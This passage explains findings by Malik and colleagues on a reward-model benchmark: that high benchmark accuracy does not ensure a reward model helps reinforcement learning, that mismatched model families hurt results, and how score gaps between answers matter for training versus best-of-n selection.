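The two tests aren't strictly comparable. One covered 17 reward models and the other 113, so the smaller test had less variety. For each of the 17, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings. This may have hidden some differences between them, because stopping at the best checkpoint particularly helps a reward model whose errors would have made the results worse later in training.

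A mismatch between the reward model and the language model mattered more than the benchmark score. Results fell sharply when the two came from different lines of models, such as when a reward model built on Llama's instruction-tuned model was used to train a Tulu model. They also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that the right reward model depends on the language model being trained, although Malik and colleagues did not test whether reward variance was the cause.

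One part of the benchmark does measure the sizes of scores, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. If it scored "red" 5, "green" 1 and a wrong answer 0, best-of-n selection would still return a correct answer whenever the samples included one. But training a language model on those scores would push it toward saying "red" much harder than away from wrong answers.

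Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They suggest using the benchmark to choose a ready-made reward model for best-of-n selection. For training, they recommend copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the language model the developer wants to train.
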